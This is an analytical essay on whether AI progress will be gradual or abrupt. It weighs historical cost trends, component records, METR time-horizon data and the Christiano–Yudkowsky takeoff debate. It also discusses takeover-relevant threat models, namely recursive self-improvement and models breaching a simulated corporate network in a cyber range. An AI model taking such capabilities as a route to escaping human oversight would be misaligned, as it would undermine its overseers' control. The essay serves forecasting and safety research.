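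Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past trends predicted the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each year with enough data, they pretended not to know the future, worked out the average rate of change over the previous five years, and projected it up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

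log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

Shocks add up over time in this model, so forecasts are less accurate for years further ahead. After Farmer and Lafond let each year's shock partly carry over into the next, the errors grew about as fast as the model predicted. They found little sign of the unusually frequent extreme errors one would expect if costs often jumped. Trends sometimes broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

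Solar panels show how far this is from a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. Their cost fell by about 10% a year, and a typical yearly shock was around 15%. To get ten years ahead of trend in one year, the cost would have to fall to about 37% of its expected level, a shock nearly seven times the typical size. To get a hundred years ahead, it would have to fall to about 1/22,000 of its expected level. A metric that grows by 0.4% a year, as warship size did before the *Great Eastern*, would be a hundred years ahead if it were only 49% above its trend. Costs therefore look smooth partly because they were already falling so fast.

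The sample favours smooth trends in other ways too. Farmer and Lafond used whatever data were available, mostly on chemicals and often covering only 15 or 20 years, and dropped 13 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement. Each series follows one technology, so if a new product suddenly undercut an old one, the jump would not appear in either series. The results fit the effort argument, but without a comparison group of neglected metrics they cannot show that effort is the reason. Farmer and Lafond suggest that data on patents, production and research spending could improve cost forecasts, and the same data might also provide the measure of effort that the study lacks.

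Some metrics improve in jumps even under commercial competition. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied catalogue records for 1.74 million electronic components. They tracked the level reached by the best 1% of each year's products on 29 specifications, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and looked for gains of more than about 26% over the previous record. Of the 63 bursts of progress, 49 lasted a single year. In the three years beginning with such a gain, the first year accounted for 79% of the total improvement on average. That share is high partly because the period is chosen to begin with a big gain, but it is still far above the third that perfectly even progress would give.

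Most of these steps would be too small to count as discontinuities. For a component that improves by 10% a year, a 26% gain is between two and three years of progress. Eighteen of the bursts included a gain of more than 2.5-fold, which would be nearly ten years of progress at that rate. M'Hamdi and Jeong also found that, for the typical specification, only about 1.5% of products came within 25% of the record. Most products evidently do not need to be the best on any one specification, so manufacturers may face constant pressure to cut costs but work on a particular record only occasionally.

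## Are AI capabilities like the metrics that jumped?

Christiano applies the effort argument to AI. Companies compete to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise without large jumps. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his forecast that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, will double within a four-year period before it doubles within a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

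Shah considered a more extreme event, a very large jump just as AI reaches roughly human level, and put its chance well below 5%, before allowing for the possibility that this way of estimating was wrong. Shah's reasons included how specific that moment was and how much work had already gone into AI over 60 years. Nobody could point to anything that seemed likely to cause such a jump, whereas Shah thought the physics behind nuclear weapons and spaceflight had probably made those jumps predictable, though this may be hindsight. The jump would also be far bigger than most in Sempere's survey, taking the world from something like normal life to catastrophe with little in between.

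In 2018, AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a jump near AGI and found none of them convincing, though it considered the question open. One of them resembles the threshold crossing of 1919. To replace a person entirely, a system must be good enough at every part of the job, and by then it will be far better than people at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe enough to go anywhere might be much better than any human at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when such cars become common. AI Impacts replied that new technology can usually help people before it replaces them. A program that does half of a programmer's work is worth paying for, unlike an aeroplane that could carry passengers only halfway across the Atlantic.

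### The comparison with human evolution

Humans are the main counterexample to gradual progress in intelligence. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first made little difference to the world, while the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. If a modest change to a brain can have such large effects, perhaps a modest change to an AI system can too.

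Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. Chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at either, so simple changes that would have made them much better could go unused for millions of years. Evolution produces steady improvement on the metric it is optimizing, but other metrics can change very fast. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful from the start. AI Impacts made the same argument and added that somebody trying to design human-like animals could probably have made ones with chimpanzee-sized brains that were only somewhat worse than us. It also doubted that individual intelligence explains all of human success, since language lets people share innovations.

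Yudkowsky drew a different lesson in a 2021 exchange with Christiano about *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that human brains evolved for making handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet turned out to be capable of nuclear physics. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so some small set of changes must improve performance in many areas at once. AI developers might also find a small set of design changes with that effect.

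This argument shows that such designs exist, which is more than Christiano acknowledges in his reply, but not that developers will find one before they have built weaker systems that are already very useful. Christiano's explanation of why evolution skipped the useful intermediate stages is plausible, but he is explaining a single case after the fact.

Even a gradual transition might be short. Humans took about seven million years to evolve from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, or 1.4% of the time since animals began to diversify in the Cambrian. The same share of AI's history from 1955 to 2021 is about one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this comparison forced, and we can't use it to predict how long the transition will take.

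### How a smooth curve can hide a leap

Yudkowsky also argues that progress can look gradual on a metric somebody picks afterwards while the things people care about change abruptly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper the year it goes from 5 to 15, but everything in society changes the year it goes from 66 to 200.

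He compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, a single neutron starts a chain of about 1,000 before the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the reaction keeps growing. An AI that improves AI might cross a similar threshold after a very small change in design.

Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. At some point, people and AI together will make progress twice as fast as people would alone. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three months. This is very fast, but it includes a stage when anyone measuring the speed of research could see what was happening. He did expect an abrupt takeoff if people refused or were unable to use AI for research and then suddenly started using it.

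Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought the word "discontinuity" misdescribed his view. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes him as expecting new kinds of system to start on much steeper curves, as Google's search engine did when it improved very quickly between not working and working a little. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games, learned without great jumps. But its makers had rebuilt the design of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, rather than just training it more, and the new system learned faster. Soares thought a system like this might sometimes pass all of human knowledge in an afternoon.

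Grace replied that by a discontinuity she usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one. A steep learning curve produces a discontinuity in her sense if it takes a new system far beyond its predecessors, and she did not see why the curve would matter otherwise. I think this removes most of the disagreement about words, but it leaves open how often a redesigned system beats the old record by a wide margin.

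Go is the best-known candidate for such a jump in AI. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo contained little that was new and still broke the trend. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Go programs could improve so much because people had invested extremely little in them. He guessed in 2021 that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and development and expected this to reach trillions, so nobody would be building AGI in a field as neglected as Go had been.

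AI Impacts said it would change its mind if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity in a metric that people had already been trying to improve.

### What the AI trends show

The AI Impacts collection includes two AI trends, image recognition and chess, and neither had a substantial jump. The ratings of the best chess programs jumped in 2007 by the equivalent of a bit over five years of progress.

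The most widely used trend today comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

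This trend is fast, but departures from it have been small when measured in years. Early in 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year already looked much too conservative. At a doubling every seven months, the successor should have reached 6.4 hours, so it was about six months ahead of trend. METR's margin of error for the successor ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even 66 hours would have been only two years ahead.

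The same was true of 2025, when developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that time horizons were growing perhaps 50% faster than in the past, but saw no very large jumps. In 2021 Christiano had predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", while Yudkowsky expected various jumps. The record so far looks more like Christiano's prediction.

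However, some doublings of task length require a larger gain in ability than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Within the two-to-30-minute range, a small improvement in ability could produce a big jump in time horizon.

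Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for breaks in the trend by fitting eight kinds of curve to four metrics and checking how well each predicted later results. On three metrics, the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth metric, which tests models on machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

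These results fit poorly with a simple version of the effort argument. The three metrics that sped up mostly measure programming and mathematics, which developers had explicitly targeted, while the fourth used a setup they had not focused on. Concentrated effort seems to have made progress less even, at least for a while. But several smoothly accelerating curves fitted each metric nearly as well, so it is unclear how much of the change was a jump.

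Progress inside Anthropic is similarly uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work on AI research probably caused most of the increase. If so, this is close to the intermediate stage Christiano described in 2021.

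Data on the public models alone would also fit a single step up with Claude Mythos and no change of pace, but METR's data on unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fitted well. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

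Some of this year's most dramatic results have no earlier trend to compare them with. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. AI Impacts' linear formula would divide this gain by a previous yearly gain of about zero, giving an enormous and meaningless number of years. Designers of such tests also look for problems that current models fail, which makes a steep rise from a low score more likely.

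A result from the UK AI Security Institute looks more like a threshold crossing. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. An attack like this has many steps and fails if any of them fails, so steady improvement can look abrupt. With 30 independent steps, for instance, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about once in 800 attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time succeeds in about three quarters of its attempts. Another model had also given warning in April, when it became the first to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network. The December test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company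 would be harder to break into.

### Why counting in years works badly for AI

None of the AI trends with enough history shows a jump of ten years, but hardly anything could on a metric that grows as fast as METR's. The *Great Eastern*'s roughly sixfold jump in size equals about 400 years of growth in naval ships. For time horizons, the same jump is

log₂ 6 × 3.6 months ≈ 2.6 doublings × 3.6 months ≈ 9 months

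Ten years at this pace is 33 doublings, or about a ten-billion-fold increase. Starting from 27 hours, a model ten years ahead of trend could do tasks that would take a person more than 100 million years of full-time work. A large discontinuity, which is one hundred years of progress, would multiply the time horizon by about 10¹⁰⁰.

AI metrics that improve more slowly have the same problem. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, a sixfold jump would equal one year of progress, and a ten-year jump would have to be about 60-million-fold.

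The lack of ten-year discontinuities in AI is therefore very weak evidence that AI won't change the world suddenly. If a new model raised the time horizon a hundredfold overnight, from a few days of work to more than a year, that would count as a jump of only two years under AI Impacts' method.

### Which AI metric is the important one?

Christiano's prediction is about usefulness, which benchmarks measure only indirectly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. At the growth rate in METR's trend, performance on real work lags the benchmark by about a year and a half, and Naam thinks the gap is growing.

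Poor judgement may be part of the reason. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). If poor judgement is what mainly holds models back in real work, fixing it could suddenly make them much more useful, as longer range did for aircraft. If models have many separate weaknesses, their usefulness will probably rise more gradually.

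The choice of metric has also become a policy question. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text:

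perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better.

Perplexity tends to improve smoothly, which makes it convenient for setting limits but may hide important changes. During the 2021 debate, commenters pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had roughly followed the existing trend in predicting text. But it could also learn new tasks from a few examples, which nobody seemed to have forecast from that trend.

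Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also thought that limits on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. This objection is serious because the jump Epoch AI found in reasoning models came with heavier use of reinforcement learning, among other changes.

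For the argument about fast takeoff, a more important metric is how much AI speeds up AI research, since Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what happens as that speedup grows. The closest thing to a public measurement is METR's estimate for Anthropic, which ranges from a modest 1.3 times to 3 times.
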